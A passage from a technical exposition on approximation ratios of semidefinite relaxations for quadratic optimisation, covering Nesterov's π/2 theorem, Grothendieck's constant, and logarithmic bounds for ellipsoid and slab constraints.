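For sign vectors, (1 − xᵢxⱼ)/2 equals (xᵢ − xⱼ)²/4, so the weight of a cut is a sum of squares, which is a quadratic form with a positive semidefinite matrix. A general positive semidefinite matrix may have off-diagonal entries of both signs, so the edge-by-edge comparison no longer works. Nesterov's theorem proves SDP ≤ (π/2)·OPT for all positive semidefinite matrices by comparing whole matrices.

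Write arcsin[X] for the matrix with entries arcsin Xᵢⱼ. By the arcsine formula, the rounded vector has the average value (2/π)⟨A, arcsin[X]⟩. The key step is the inequality

arcsin[X] − X ⪰ 0.

It follows from the power series arcsin t = t + t³/6 + 3t⁵/40 + …, in which all coefficients are positive. Subtracting X removes the first term and leaves positive multiples of the matrices with entries Xᵢⱼ³, Xᵢⱼ⁵ and so on. Each of these matrices is positive semidefinite. If three independent random vectors each have X as their matrix of average products, then their entrywise product has the matrix of average products with entries Xᵢⱼ³, and any matrix of average products is positive semidefinite. The same argument works for the higher powers.

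The inner product of two positive semidefinite matrices is never negative. If B = E[wwᵀ], then ⟨A, B⟩ is the average of wᵀAw, which is nonnegative when A ⪰ 0. With B = arcsin[X] − X this gives

OPT ≥ (2/π)⟨A, arcsin[X]⟩ ≥ (2/π)⟨A, X⟩ = (2/π)·SDP.

Gasnikov and colleagues point out that the proof uses the condition A ⪰ 0 only in the second inequality. The sampling, the arcsine formula and the inequality between X and arcsin[X] hold for every objective.

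The second inequality can fail, for example, with the objective −x₁x₂ + 1.5x₁x₃ + 1.5x₂x₃ and the feasible matrix with X₁₂ = 1 and X₁₃ = X₂₃ = 1/2. The relaxed value is −1 + 0.75 + 0.75 = 0.5. Rounding leaves the average of x₁x₂ at 1 and lowers the averages of the other two products to 1/3, so the average value is −1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 0. The inequality requires at least 0.32. This matrix is not optimal for the objective, so the example invalidates the proof but does not disprove the ratio. If every term aᵢⱼXᵢⱼ were nonnegative, the inequality would hold for any A, since |arcsin t| ≥ |t|. It can fail when rounding shrinks negative terms less than positive ones.

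The theorem also allows constraints that involve only the squares of the variables. Nesterov lets the vector of squares (x₁², …, xₙ²) range over any bounded convex set that contains a strictly positive vector. If the relaxed solution has mean squares dᵢ², rounding sets entry i to dᵢ or −dᵢ, matching the sign of ξᵢ. The squared entries equal the relaxed mean squares, so every draw satisfies all of these constraints, and the factor π/2 does not depend on their number. Such constraints include ellipsoids whose axes are parallel to the coordinate axes. For ellipsoids in general position, the bound grows with the logarithm of their number because rounding can violate them.

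### Arbitrary objectives, measured by range

Even without the condition A ⪰ 0, the range of the relaxation is within a constant factor of the true range. Nesterov (1997) proved such a bound for sign vectors in *Quality of semidefinite relaxation for nonconvex quadratic optimization*, and his 1998 paper extends such bounds to convex constraints on the squares of the variables.

Let SDPmin be the minimum of ⟨A, X⟩ over the feasible set of the relaxation. It is a lower bound on MIN, the true minimum. The dual of this minimisation provides a diagonal matrix D such that A − D ⪰ 0 and the entries of D add up to SDPmin. On sign vectors, xᵀDx is always equal to SDPmin, so subtracting D from A only subtracts a constant from the objective. The π/2 theorem applies to A − D:

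OPT − SDPmin ≥ (2/π)(SDP − SDPmin).

The same argument with −A in place of A gives

SDP − MIN ≥ (2/π)(SDP − SDPmin).

The left-hand sides add up to (SDP − SDPmin) + (OPT − MIN). Adding the inequalities and rearranging therefore yields

SDP − SDPmin ≤ π/(4 − π) · (OPT − MIN).

The relaxed range is at most 3.66 times the true range. The gap at the upper end alone is at most 1 − 2/π of the relaxed range, so

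SDP − OPT ≤ (π − 2)/(4 − π) · (OPT − MIN) ≈ 1.33(OPT − MIN).

Smaller constants also appear in the literature for the same problem. In *Semidefinite Programming Relaxations of Nonconvex Quadratic Optimization*, Nesterov, Wolkowicz and Ye show that a weighted average of SDP and SDPmin, with about 0.746 of the weight on SDP, differs from OPT by less than 2/5 of the true range. Using the diagonal of A lowers the error to 12/37. But these averages can lie below OPT, so a certificate has to use SDP itself, and the argument above gives a constant of 1.33 for that.

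### Bilinear objectives and Grothendieck's inequality

Suppose the variables are divided into two groups, x and y, and the objective is the sum of terms aᵢⱼxᵢyⱼ. The matrix of this quadratic form in all the variables has a zero diagonal, so it is indefinite unless every coefficient is zero. Nesterov's π/2 theorem therefore does not apply, but the ratio still has a constant bound.

The range theorem gives one such bound. Replacing x by −x reverses the sign of the objective, so MIN = −OPT and SDPmin = −SDP, and the ratio is at most 3.66. Nesterov's refinement with the diagonal lowers the bound to about 2.29 and still allows convex constraints on the squares. For sign constraints alone, Alexander Grothendieck proved a constant bound in 1953, in work on functional analysis. The smallest constant that holds for every coefficient matrix is Grothendieck's constant, K_G.

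Jean-Louis Krivine proved in 1977 that K_G is at most π/(2 ln(1 + √2)), or about 1.782. His method changes the matrix of average products before sampling. Let c = ln(1 + √2) ≈ 0.881, the number whose hyperbolic sine is 1. From the relaxed solution X, build a matrix Y as follows:

- for two variables of the same group, the entry is sinh(cXᵢⱼ)
- for one variable from each group, the entry is sin(cXᵢⱼ).

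The diagonal entries of Y are sinh c = 1. The series for sinh and sin contain the same odd powers with the same coefficients, except that every second coefficient of sin is negative. Y is therefore a sum of positive multiples of entrywise odd powers of X, with the signs in the blocks that pair x with y reversed in every second term. Reversing these signs amounts to replacing y by −y in the random vector, so each term, and therefore Y, is positive semidefinite.

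Sampling a Gaussian vector with the matrix Y and taking signs gives

E[xᵢyⱼ] = (2/π) arcsin(sin(cXᵢⱼ)) = (2c/π)Xᵢⱼ.

Every term of the objective shrinks by the same factor, 0.561, whatever the sign of its coefficient, so the ratio is at most 1/0.561 = 1.782. The method depends on the two groups because Y distorts products within a group, and this distortion does not affect the objective only because the objective contains no such products.

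The exact value of K_G is unknown. Krivine conjectured that his bound was exact, but *The Grothendieck constant is strictly smaller than Krivine's bound* (2011) disproved this without stating a new number. From below, the best bound since the 1980s was 1.6769, due to Alexander Davie and James Reeds. *The Grothendieck Constant is Strictly Larger than Davie-Reeds' Bound* (2026) improved it by a very small amount. Li, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon AI Research for Grothendieck Constant*, report that

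1.7135 ≤ K_G ≤ 1.7818,

where the lower bound is 6π/11. *New Lower and Upper Bounds for the Grothendieck Constant* (2026) contains the proofs. Earlier lower bounds came from explicit matrices with a large gap. The new one instead limits what any rounding method of Krivine's general type can achieve, and Assaf Naor and Oded Regev had shown that such methods come arbitrarily close to K_G. An AI system that Li and colleagues directed found this bound, and they then checked its proof.

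### General zero-diagonal objectives and the logarithm

If A has a zero diagonal but no division into two groups, the ratio can grow with n. The zero diagonal keeps the ratio meaningful because independent random signs then give an average objective value of zero, so OPT is nonnegative, and positive unless A = 0.

Moses Charikar and Anthony Wirth proved in 2004 that the ratio is at most of order ln n. Their rounding first divides the Gaussian vector ξ by a threshold T and clips each entry to the interval from −1 to 1, giving a vector z. When the diagonal of A is zero, xᵀAx is linear in each variable separately, so one can move the entries of z to 1 or −1 one at a time without lowering the objective. OPT is therefore at least the average of zᵀAz.

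To estimate this average, let r be the part of ξ that clipping removes, so Tz = ξ − r. Then

T²·E[zᵀAz] = SDP − 2E[ξᵀAr] + E[rᵀAr].

Each entry of r has a mean square of at most e^(−T²/2). The error terms may still be large compared with SDP, because SDPmin can be far below −SDP, though it is never below −(n − 1)·SDP. This bound holds because a matrix X that attains SDPmin has no eigenvalue above n, so (nI − X)/(n − 1) is also feasible. Its objective value, −SDPmin/(n − 1), is therefore at most SDP.

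This limits both error terms. Let s be r rescaled to mean square 1. Then ξᵀAs is the value of the quadratic form at (ξ + s)/2 minus its value at (ξ − s)/2, so its average is at most SDP − SDPmin, which is at most n·SDP. Consequently,

T²·OPT ≥ SDP·(1 − 2n·e^(−T²/4) − n·e^(−T²/2)).

With T² = 4 ln(8n), the bracket is at least 0.74 for n ≥ 2, and

SDP ≤ 5.4 ln(8n)·OPT.

For n = 1,000 the bound is about 49. A more careful choice of T would lower the constant, but the logarithm arises because clipping errors must stay below 1/n of the relaxed value.

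Noga Alon, Konstantin Makarychev, Yury Makarychev and Assaf Naor proved that the ratio grows in proportion to ln n for some matrices, so no better analysis can remove the logarithm. Sanjeev Arora and co-authors constructed explicit matrices with a ratio of order ln n/ln ln n. They also showed that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio below a certain power of ln n, unless every problem in NP has an algorithm only slightly slower than polynomial.

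The range theorem still holds for these matrices, so SDP − OPT is at most 1.33(OPT − MIN). The ratio SDP/OPT can therefore reach 20 only if −MIN is at least 13 times OPT. In general, the ratio can be large only when the objective can fall much further below zero than it can rise above it.

### How sharp the constants are

The constant 1.138 for maximum cut is the best possible for this relaxation. Uriel Feige and Gideon Schechtman showed this with graphs built from points on a high-dimensional sphere, in which nearly all edges join points about 133.6° apart. The positions of the points are a feasible solution of the relaxation, and each edge contributes about 0.845 to the objective. The best cut is close to a division into two hemispheres and contains only 0.742 of the edges. The ratio of the two numbers approaches 1.138.

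Xu and Zhang attribute this gap to an earlier construction by Howard Karloff, but on Karloff's graphs the relaxed value equals the true maximum. The loss there comes from the rounding, because the random cut has on average only about 0.878 of the maximum weight. This loss does not affect a certificate. On the 5-cycle, by contrast, the rounding is perfect but the bound is loose. In Goemans and Williamson's preliminary experiments on several types of random graphs, the rounded cut usually had at least 96% of the optimal weight.

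A sphere also gives the worst cases for Nesterov's theorem. Spread n unit vectors evenly over the sphere in k dimensions and let A be the matrix of their inner products. The objective is then the squared length of a signed sum of the vectors. For large n, the relaxed value approaches n²/k and the true maximum approaches n²m², where m is the average absolute value of one coordinate of a random unit vector. For k = 3, m is 1/2 and their ratio is 4/3. As k increases, m² approaches 2/(πk) and the ratio approaches π/2.

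In this example the matrix A, divided by nothing and used as X, is itself an optimal relaxed solution up to a vanishing error, and its rank is k. The worst ratio therefore appears only at high rank. Hildebrand (2021), in *Improving the constant in Nesterov's π/2-theorem*, proves that a low-rank solution guarantees a better constant:

| Rank of the relaxed solution | Bound on SDP/OPT for A ⪰ 0 |
|---|---|
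| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.234 |
| 3 | 1.333 |
| 4 | 1.388 |
| 5 | 1.422 |
| 6 | 1.446 |

Nesterov's proof subtracts X from arcsin[X] and requires the remainder to be positive semidefinite for matrices of every rank. If the rank is at most k, one can subtract a larger multiple of X. To find the largest multiple, Hildebrand replaces the power series of the arcsine with an expansion in Gegenbauer polynomials, orthogonal polynomials suited to the sphere in k dimensions. His constant is 1/(km²), which equals the limiting ratio of the sphere example, so it cannot be improved for any rank.

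The relaxation always has an optimal solution whose rank k satisfies k(k + 1)/2 ≤ n, so the table gives a bound that depends only on n. For n = 5, the rank is at most 2 and the ratio at most 1.234. For n = 1,000, the rank can be as high as 44, and the bound of about 1.55 is only slightly better than π/2. If solving the relaxation yields a solution of rank 3, the ratio is at most 1.333 for any n. Low dimension also helps with bilinear objectives. *Grothendieck's Theorem, past and present* (2011) reports Krivine's results that the constant is √2 for vectors in two dimensions and at most π/2 in four.

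Another relaxation or a different kind of method might still improve on these constants. For maximum cut, Johan Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to guarantee more than 16/17 of the optimum, which corresponds to a ratio below 1.0625. Subhash Khot, Guy Kindler, Elchanan Mossel and Ryan O'Donnell raised this threshold to 1.138, matching the relaxation's ratio, under the unproven Unique Games Conjecture. In a unique game, each variable receives one of k labels. Each constraint links two variables, and for every label of one variable, exactly one label of the other satisfies it. The conjecture, as *Approximation Algorithms for Maximum Cut* (2024) states it, is that for any ε, δ > 0 there is a k for which it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which some labelling satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε of the constraints from games in which no labelling satisfies more than a fraction δ.

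If the conjecture is true and P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a ratio below 1.138 for maximum cut. This limit applies to upper bounds as well as rounding algorithms, because an efficient upper bound that was always within a factor of 1.13 of OPT would itself approximate the maximum more closely than the limit allows. Gasnikov and colleagues report a corresponding result for positive semidefinite objectives, where the conjecture rules out any factor better than π/2.

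## Ellipsoids with a common centre: the logarithmic bound

Sign rounding can violate constraints that mix variables, such as (x₁ + x₂)² ≤ 1. A theorem still bounds the approximation ratio for these constraints, but the bound grows logarithmically with the number of constraints.

### The theorem and its premises

Nemirovski, Roos and Terlaky (1999), in *On maximization of quadratic form over intersection of ellipsoids with common center*, study the problem

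maximise xᵀAx subject to xᵀAₖx ≤ 1 for k = 1, …, m

and its relaxation

maximise ⟨A, X⟩ subject to ⟨Aₖ, X⟩ ≤ 1 for all k, X ⪰ 0.

The premises are:

- the objective is homogeneous, and A may be any symmetric matrix, including an indefinite one
- every Aₖ is positive semidefinite
- the sum A₁ + … + Aₘ is positive definite.

Under these premises,

SDP ≤ 2 ln(2m²)·OPT.

The bound contains neither the number of variables nor any entry of the matrices. Nemirovski, Roos and Terlaky express it as a relative accuracy of 1 − 1/(2 ln(2m²)). For m = 10, the relative accuracy is 0.906, which corresponds to a ratio of 10.6.

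If Aₖ is positive definite, the constraint describes an ellipsoid centred at zero. If Aₖ is only positive semidefinite, the ellipsoid is infinitely long in some directions. In the extreme case, Aₖ = aaᵀ has rank one, and the constraint describes a slab |a·x| ≤ 1 between two parallel planes. A box centred at zero is an intersection of n slabs.

The condition on the sum keeps the feasible set bounded, because adding all the constraints gives xᵀ(A₁ + … + Aₘ)x ≤ m, which defines an ellipsoid. The same addition bounds the matrix X in the relaxation, so an optimal solution exists. The zero vector is always feasible, so OPT is never negative.

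### The proof: random signs that leave the objective fixed

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski prove the smaller bound 3 ln(√3·m), which gave the ratio of 22.4 for 1,000 constraints in the threshold examples. Their proof also uses a random vector whose average products match the relaxed solution, but they choose its distribution so that the objective has the same value in every draw and only the constraint values vary.

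Let X be an optimal solution of the relaxation, and factor it as X = VVᵀ. The matrix VᵀAV is symmetric, so a rotation U turns it into a diagonal matrix D = Uᵀ(VᵀAV)U. Setting R = VU gives X = RRᵀ and RᵀAR = D. The diagonal entries d₁, d₂, … of D sum to ⟨A, X⟩, which is SDP.

Next, draw a vector s whose entries are independently 1 or −1 with equal probability, and set ξ = Rs. The average of ssᵀ is the identity matrix, so the average of ξξᵀ is RRᵀ = X, as required. The objective at ξ is

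ξᵀAξ = sᵀDs = d₁s₁² + d₂s₂² + … = d₁ + d₂ + … = SDP.

The squares of the signs are all 1, so the random choice of signs has no effect on the objective value. A Gaussian vector with the same average products would attain the value SDP only on average.

The constraints do vary. At ξ, the k-th constraint function equals sᵀQₖs, where Qₖ = RᵀAₖR is positive semidefinite and has trace ⟨Aₖ, X⟩ ≤ 1. (The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries.) The average of sᵀQₖs is its trace, so the constraint holds on average, but a single draw may exceed 1. To limit the excess, the proof bounds an exponential average:

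E[exp(sᵀQs/3)] ≤ √3 for every positive semidefinite Q with trace at most 1.

The first step towards this inequality is to reduce to the case where Q has rank one. Q is a sum of terms σᵢfᵢfᵢᵀ, where the fᵢ are unit vectors and the nonnegative eigenvalues σᵢ add up to at most 1. The exponential average is a convex function of the eigenvalues, so it is largest at a corner of their allowed range, where at most one eigenvalue is 1 and the rest are zero. So it is enough to bound the average of exp((f·s)²/3) for a single unit vector f.

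The second step removes the square. For a standard Gaussian variable g and any number t, the average of exp(tg) is exp(t²/2). Setting t = √(2/3)·(f·s) gives

exp((f·s)²/3) = E_g[exp(√(2/3)·g·(f·s))].

The exponent on the right is linear in s, so averaging over the independent signs gives a product of hyperbolic cosines, one for each entry fⱼ. Since cosh t ≤ exp(t²/2), the product is at most

exp(g²f₁²/3)·exp(g²f₂²/3)·… = exp(g²/3).

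The Gaussian average of exp(g²/3) is 1/√(1 − 2/3) = √3.

An exponential average of at most √3 means that large values are rare. By Markov's inequality, the probability that sᵀQₖs exceeds a number γ is less than √3·e^(−γ/3). The probability that at least one of the m constraint functions exceeds γ is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, a step known as the union bound. It is therefore less than

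m·√3·e^(−γ/3),

which equals 1 for γ = 3 ln(√3·m). So some choice of signs keeps every constraint function at or below this γ.

Finally, shrink the vector by setting x = ξ/√γ. Every constraint function falls by the factor γ, so x is feasible. The objective also falls by γ, from SDP to SDP/γ. Since x is feasible, OPT ≥ SDP/γ, or

SDP ≤ 3 ln(√3·m)·OPT.

The triangle from the section on measures is a small example. Its cut objective is ((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₁ − x₃)² + (x₂ − x₃)²)/4 over the box |xᵢ| ≤ 1, with a true maximum of 2 and a relaxed value of 2.25. One suitable R has the columns (0.866, −0.866, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, −1), plus a column of zeros. Their sum is ξ = (1.366, −0.366, −1), where the objective is exactly 2.25. The first entry violates its constraint because its square is 1.866. Dividing ξ by 1.366 gives the feasible point (1, −0.268, −0.732), with objective value 1.206. The other choices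 of sign give the same value. This draw proves that the ratio is at most 1.87, while the theorem's bound for three constraints is 4.9 and the actual ratio is 1.125.

### Where the logarithm and the premises enter

The logarithm comes from the union bound. Each constraint fails with a probability that falls exponentially in γ, so γ must grow like ln m to keep the sum of the m probabilities below 1. With only one constraint, the same proof would give a constant.

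The proof needs its premises mainly for the shrinking step. Dividing ξ by √γ divides quadratic terms by γ but linear terms only by √γ, so if a problem had both, the objective and the constraints would no longer fall by a common factor. Shrinking also requires constraints of the form xᵀAₖx ≤ 1 to be of help, since a constraint xᵀAₖx ≥ 1 or an equality constraint may hold at ξ and fail at x = ξ/√γ.

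The earlier bound on the exponential average also uses the assumption that every Aₖ is positive semidefinite. If Qₖ could have eigenvalues of both signs, they could be arbitrarily large even with a trace of at most 1, and the average would have no bound. The sum condition only ensures that the relaxation has an optimal solution to start from. The objective matrix A only needs to be symmetric, because the rotation works for any symmetric matrix.

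The proof also yields an algorithm. With the slightly larger value γ = 3 ln(2√3·m), the failure probabilities sum to at most 1/2, so each draw succeeds with probability at least 1/2. For m = 1,000, this γ is 24.5, and seven draws find a feasible point with objective value at least SDP/24.5 with more than 99% probability. Each draw ξ also gives a bound for the specific problem being solved, because the ratio is at most the largest value of the constraint functions at ξ, as with the 1.87 for the triangle.

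A logarithmic bound can also be derived without a union bound. Nemirovski, Roos and Terlaky built on Nesterov's earlier result for slabs. Substituting yₖ = aₖ·x turns a problem with m slabs |aₖ·x| ≤ 1 into a problem over a box in m variables, restricted to a linear subspace. Nesterov compares this box with the unit ball of a p-norm, the set of vectors whose absolute entries, raised to the power p, add up to at most 1. For these balls, with p ≥ 2, he guarantees a relative accuracy of 1 − 2/p, measured against the range of the objective.

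The box in n dimensions contains the p-norm ball and fits inside the same ball enlarged by a factor of n^(1/p). Enlarging the ball multiplies a quadratic objective by n^(2/p), so the guaranteed share drops from 2/p to 2/(p·n^(2/p)). A larger p brings the ball closer to the box but weakens the guarantee for the ball. The share for the box is largest at p = 2 ln n, where it equals 1/(e ln n). This corresponds to the relative accuracy of 1 − 1/(e ln n) in Nesterov's result.

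### The constants

The number 3 in the bound comes from the factor 1/3 in the exponent, which is a convenient choice but not the best one. For any c between 0 and 1/2, the same argument gives

E[exp(c·sᵀQs)] ≤ 1/√(1 − 2c).

The value of c that gives the smallest failure probability is (1 − 1/γ)/2. Each constraint then fails with a probability of at most √γ·e^(−(γ−1)/2), and the union bound works if

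γ − 1 − ln γ ≥ 2 ln m.

The value γ = 2 ln m + 2√(ln m) + 1 satisfies this condition, because e^t ≥ 1 + t + t²/2 for t = 2√(ln m). *Robust affine control of linear stochastic systems* (2018) uses this factor and credits it to Anatoly Juditsky and Nemirovski.

| Number of constraints m | 2 ln(2m²) | 3 ln(√3·m) | 2 ln m + 2√(ln m) + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.6 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| 100 | 19.8 | 15.5 | 14.5 |
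| 1,000 | 29.0 | 22.4 | 20.1 |
| 10,000 | 38.2 | 29.3 | 25.5 |

The first bound equals 4 ln m plus a constant, so the successive proofs lowered the coefficient of the logarithm from 4 to 3 to 2. The third bound is tighter than the second for 13 or more constraints. All three grow slowly, rising by between 5 and 10 when the number of constraints goes from 1,000 to 10,000. But even the smallest value in the table is far above the 1.57 that Nesterov's theorem guarantees for positive semidefinite objectives over a box.

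For small problems a simpler argument does better. The columns r₁, r₂, … of the matrix R satisfy

⟨Aₖ, X⟩ = r₁ᵀAₖr₁ + r₂ᵀAₖr₂ + … ≤ 1.

All terms are nonnegative, so each is at most 1, and every column is a feasible point. The columns' objective values add up to SDP. If X has rank r, we can choose R with r columns, and the best column has an objective value of at least SDP/r. Hence SDP ≤ r·OPT, however many constraints there are.

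As with sign constraints, some optimal solution has a low rank r, here with r(r + 1)/2 ≤ m. *Semidefinite Relaxation Bounds for Indefinite Homogeneous Quadratic Optimization* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2018) starts from such a solution in a related minimisation problem and notes that polynomial-time methods can construct it. For one or two constraints the rank is 1, so the relaxation is exact. For 10 constraints the ratio is at most 4, and for 100 it is at most 13, which is below all the values in the table. The logarithmic bounds become tighter than the rank bound at roughly 120 constraints. For 1,000 constraints the rank bound is 44.

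### A problem whose ratio grows like the logarithm

No better proof can remove the logarithm, because some problems have a ratio of that order. Nemirovski, Roos and Terlaky state that their bound is sharp in this sense, and Ben-Tal and Nemirovski add that slabs are enough to produce such a ratio. The following construction uses slabs and the simplest possible objective:

maximise ‖x‖² subject to |aₖ·x| ≤ 1 for k = 1, …, m.

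The aₖ are unit vectors in n dimensions, chosen so that every unit vector lies within distance 1 of at least one of them. We can build such a set by adding unit vectors whose distance from all previous ones is greater than 1, until no more fit. This process stops after at most 3ⁿ vectors, because the balls of radius 1/2 around them do not overlap and all lie inside a ball of radius 3/2, which has 3ⁿ times the volume of each small ball.

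To bound the true optimum, take any nonzero feasible x and let u be the unit vector in its direction. Some aₖ lies within distance 1 of u. Since both are unit vectors, aₖ·u = 1 − ‖aₖ − u‖²/2 ≥ 1/2. Multiplying by ‖x‖ and applying the constraint gives ‖x‖/2 ≤ aₖ·x ≤ 1. Every feasible vector therefore has length at most 2, so OPT ≤ 4.

In the relaxation, the identity matrix is feasible, because ⟨aₖaₖᵀ, I⟩ = ‖aₖ‖² = 1 for every k. Its objective value is n, so SDP ≥ n. The ratio is at least n/4, and since m ≤ 3ⁿ, this is at least

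ln m/(4 ln 3) ≈ 0.23 ln m.

The identity matrix describes a random vector with independent entries, each of mean square 1. The mean square of its projection on any aₖ is 1, so the vector satisfies every constraint on average, but its typical length is √n. With vectors aₖ in nearly all directions, any vector of that length violates at least one constraint by a large factor. The union bound is tight here, at least up to a constant, because a different constraint fails in almost every draw.

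The estimate of 3ⁿ vectors is higher than necessary. A standard result on covering spheres shows that about (1/sin θ)ⁿ vectors, times a polynomial factor in n, are enough to come within an angle θ of every unit vector. The argument above then gives OPT ≤ 1/cos²θ and a ratio of at least n·cos²θ. In high dimensions, this lower bound on the ratio is about 1.74 ln m for θ = 60°, the angle that corresponds to distance 1, and 1.93 ln m for θ = 75°. It approaches 2 ln m as θ approaches 90°, so the coefficient 2 in the last column of the table is the best possible.

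For a fixed angle, the number of constraints in this construction grows exponentially with the dimension. This growth is needed to keep the ratio above a fixed fraction of n, since the ratio never exceeds 2 ln m + 2√(ln m) + 1. A certification problem with a few constraints per variable is very different. But if the objective may be indefinite, n constraints are enough for a logarithmic ratio. A form with a zero diagonal has the same maximum over the box |xᵢ| ≤ 1 as over the sign vectors. In the relaxation, raising each Xᵢᵢ to 1 leaves the objective unchanged. The box problem therefore has the same ratio as the sign problem, and for the matrices of Alon and his co-authors this ratio grows like ln n.

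### Ellitopes and bilinear objectives

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski prove their bound for a larger family of sets, which they call ellitopes. Instead of the fixed limit 1 in every constraint, an ellitope allows limits that depend on one another:

xᵀSₖx ≤ tₖ for k = 1, …, K, for some t in a set T.

The matrices Sₖ satisfy the same conditions as the Aₖ. The set T is bounded, closed and convex, and has a nonempty interior. It consists of nonnegative vectors and, for each vector in it, contains all smaller nonnegative ones. Any linear image of an ellitope is also an ellitope. The p-norm ball with p ≥ 2 is an ellitope, with the constraints xᵢ² ≤ tᵢ and a bound on the sum of the tᵢ^(p/2). Intersections and sums of ellitopes are ellitopes, but the convex hull of several ellitopes need not be one.

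The ratio over an ellitope is at most 3 ln(√3·K). The proof is nearly the same as before, except that the relaxation now optimizes over a vector of limits t as well as X, and the matrices Qₖ have trace at most tₖ instead of 1. When tₖ is positive, dividing Qₖ by tₖ restores the trace bound of 1. When tₖ is zero, Qₖ is also zero and the constraint holds in every draw.

Because the bound holds for all objectives, *On Design of Polyhedral Estimates in Linear Inverse Problems* (2022) can restate it as a property of the relaxation's feasible set. Every feasible X of the relaxation is a sum of terms λⱼxⱼxⱼᵀ, where the xⱼ are feasible points of the original problem and the nonnegative weights λⱼ add up to at most 3 ln(√3·K). If the weights added up to at most 1 for every X, the relaxation would be exact for every objective. The paper also gives a randomised algorithm that finds such a sum, but with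 a larger limit on the total weight, 2√2·ln(4n²K) in n dimensions, which is about 63 if n and K are both 1,000.

For bilinear objectives, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski refine the bound. Suppose the objective is yᵀBx, where x lies in an ellitope with K constraints and y in a separate one with L constraints. The ratio is then at most

3√(ln(4K)·ln(4L)).

In the proof, the random signs again keep the objective fixed, but x shrinks by a factor of √(3 ln(4K)) and y by √(3 ln(4L)), so the objective shrinks by the product of the two. Treating x and y as a single vector would force both to shrink by the larger factor. Separate scaling helps when one set is much simpler than the other. With 1,000 constraints on x and a single ball for y, it gives a ratio of 10.2 instead of 22.4. With 500 constraints on each, it gives 22.8, which is no improvement.

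### Why a redundant constraint raises the bound

Adding a constraint raises m and therefore the bound. For instance, doubling the number of constraints adds 3 ln 2, or about 2.1, to 3 ln(√3·m). But an additional constraint cannot raise the relaxed value, and if every feasible point already satisfies it, OPT stays the same, so the actual ratio cannot rise.

Both effects are visible in the triangle example. Over the box, the cut objective is never more than 2, so the constraint

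(x₁ − x₂)² + (x₁ − x₃)² + (x₂ − x₃)² ≤ 8

is redundant. Dividing it by 8 puts it in the form that the theorem requires. In the relaxation it is not redundant, because it limits the relaxed objective to 2 and so removes the gap. The ratio falls from 1.125 to 1, while the bound 3 ln(√3·m) rises from 4.9 to 5.8.

The larger bound is still true but weaker, so there is no contradiction. The number m does not measure how loose the relaxation is. It appears in the proof because the union bound adds up m failure probabilities, as if no two constraints ever failed in the same draw. Ten copies of one constraint always fail together, but the proof counts their failure probability ten times.

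We can correct the count. Suppose that p of the m constraints already describe the whole feasible set. Dropping the others leaves OPT unchanged and can only raise the relaxed value, from SDP to some SDPₚ. The theorem applies to the smaller problem, so

SDP ≤ SDPₚ ≤ 3 ln(√3·p)·OPT.

The theorem therefore holds with p in place of m, so redundant constraints need not be counted. There is no reason to leave one out of a certificate just because it increases m.

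Constraints that the relaxed solution X satisfies with slack also matter less than the formula suggests, even if they are not redundant. If ⟨Aₖ, X⟩ equals τₖ < 1, the matrix Qₖ has trace τₖ, and the probability that its constraint function exceeds γ is less than √3·e^(−γ/(3τₖ)). The ratio is at most γ whenever these probability bounds sum to at most 1. If 10 of 1,000 constraints hold with equality at X and the other 990 have τₖ = 1/4, the ratio is at most about 8.6, which is nearly the same bound as for a problem with 10 constraints. The general formula gives 22.4. Computing the smaller bound requires solving the relaxation first, but it does not require OPT.

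## What happens when a premise is dropped

The logarithmic bound assumes that every constraint has the form xᵀAₖx ≤ 1 with a positive semidefinite matrix Aₖ, that the problem has no linear terms, and that the sum of the constraint matrices is positive definite. The last condition matters little as long as all the matrices are positive semidefinite, because the proof works for any feasible matrix X. It therefore applies to a sequence of matrices whose values approach SDP, even if no optimal matrix exists. The other premises matter more. Without them, the bound can stay logarithmic, grow with the square of the number of constraints, or disappear.

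### One indefinite constraint

Ben-Tal, Nemirovski and Roos (2002), in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Quadratic and Conic-Quadratic Problems*, allow one constraint xᵀA₀x ≤ 1 with an indefinite matrix in addition to m positive semidefinite ones. They assume that some combination of all the constraint matrices with nonnegative weights is positive definite. Their approximate S-lemma bounds the ratio by

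2 ln(16n²·(rank A₁ + … + rank Aₘ)),

where n is the number of variables. He and colleagues removed n from the bound:

SDP ≤ 2 ln(174mμ)·OPT.

Here μ is the smaller of m and the largest rank among the matrices AₖX, where X is an optimal solution of the relaxation. If the m positive semidefinite constraints are slabs, μ is 1. For 1,000 slabs in 1,000 variables, the first bound is 47.0 and the second is 24.1. For 1,000 general constraints, setting μ = m makes the second bound 37.9. The relaxation has an optimal solution of rank at most 44, and using it as X lowers the bound to 31.7.

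Both proofs use the random signs that keep the objective fixed at SDP. The positive semidefinite constraints may exceed their limit by a logarithmic factor, because the final shrinking step corrects this. The indefinite constraint must meet a stricter condition, that its value in the draw is no larger than its average, which is at most 1. Both proofs therefore depend on how often a draw meets this condition.

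The constraint value minus its average is a weighted sum of products of signs sᵢsⱼ with i ≠ j, so its mean is zero. A variable with mean zero can be positive almost always if its rare negative values are very large. Ben-Tal et al. showed that the sum is zero or negative with probability above 1/(8n²), and conjectured a lower bound of 1/4 for every n. He et al. proved a lower bound of 1/87 by showing that the average fourth power of the sum is at most 39 times the square of its variance, which rules out negative values that are both very rare and very large.

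The remaining constraints must then fail with a total probability below 1/87 instead of 1. Each fails with a probability of at most 2μe^(−α/2) if the limit is α, so the condition is

2mμ·e^(−α/2) ≤ 1/87,

and the smallest suitable α is 2 ln(174mμ). Without the indefinite constraint, the same calculation gives 2 ln(2mμ). The indefinite constraint therefore adds 2 ln 87, or about 8.9, to the bound, whatever the number of other constraints. If the conjectured 1/4 is correct, it adds only 2.8.

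### Two indefinite constraints

A second indefinite constraint breaks this argument because the draws that satisfy one may all violate the other. The relaxation can still be exact. *On the S-procedure and some variants* (Derinkuyu and Pınar, 2006) describes a theorem of Boris Polyak for problems with exactly two homogeneous constraints and at least three variables. The relaxation is exact for these problems if some combination of the two matrices is positive definite and some point satisfies both constraints strictly.

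He and colleagues give an example without such a combination:

maximise x₁² + x₁x₂ subject to x₁x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁² − x₂² ≤ 1.

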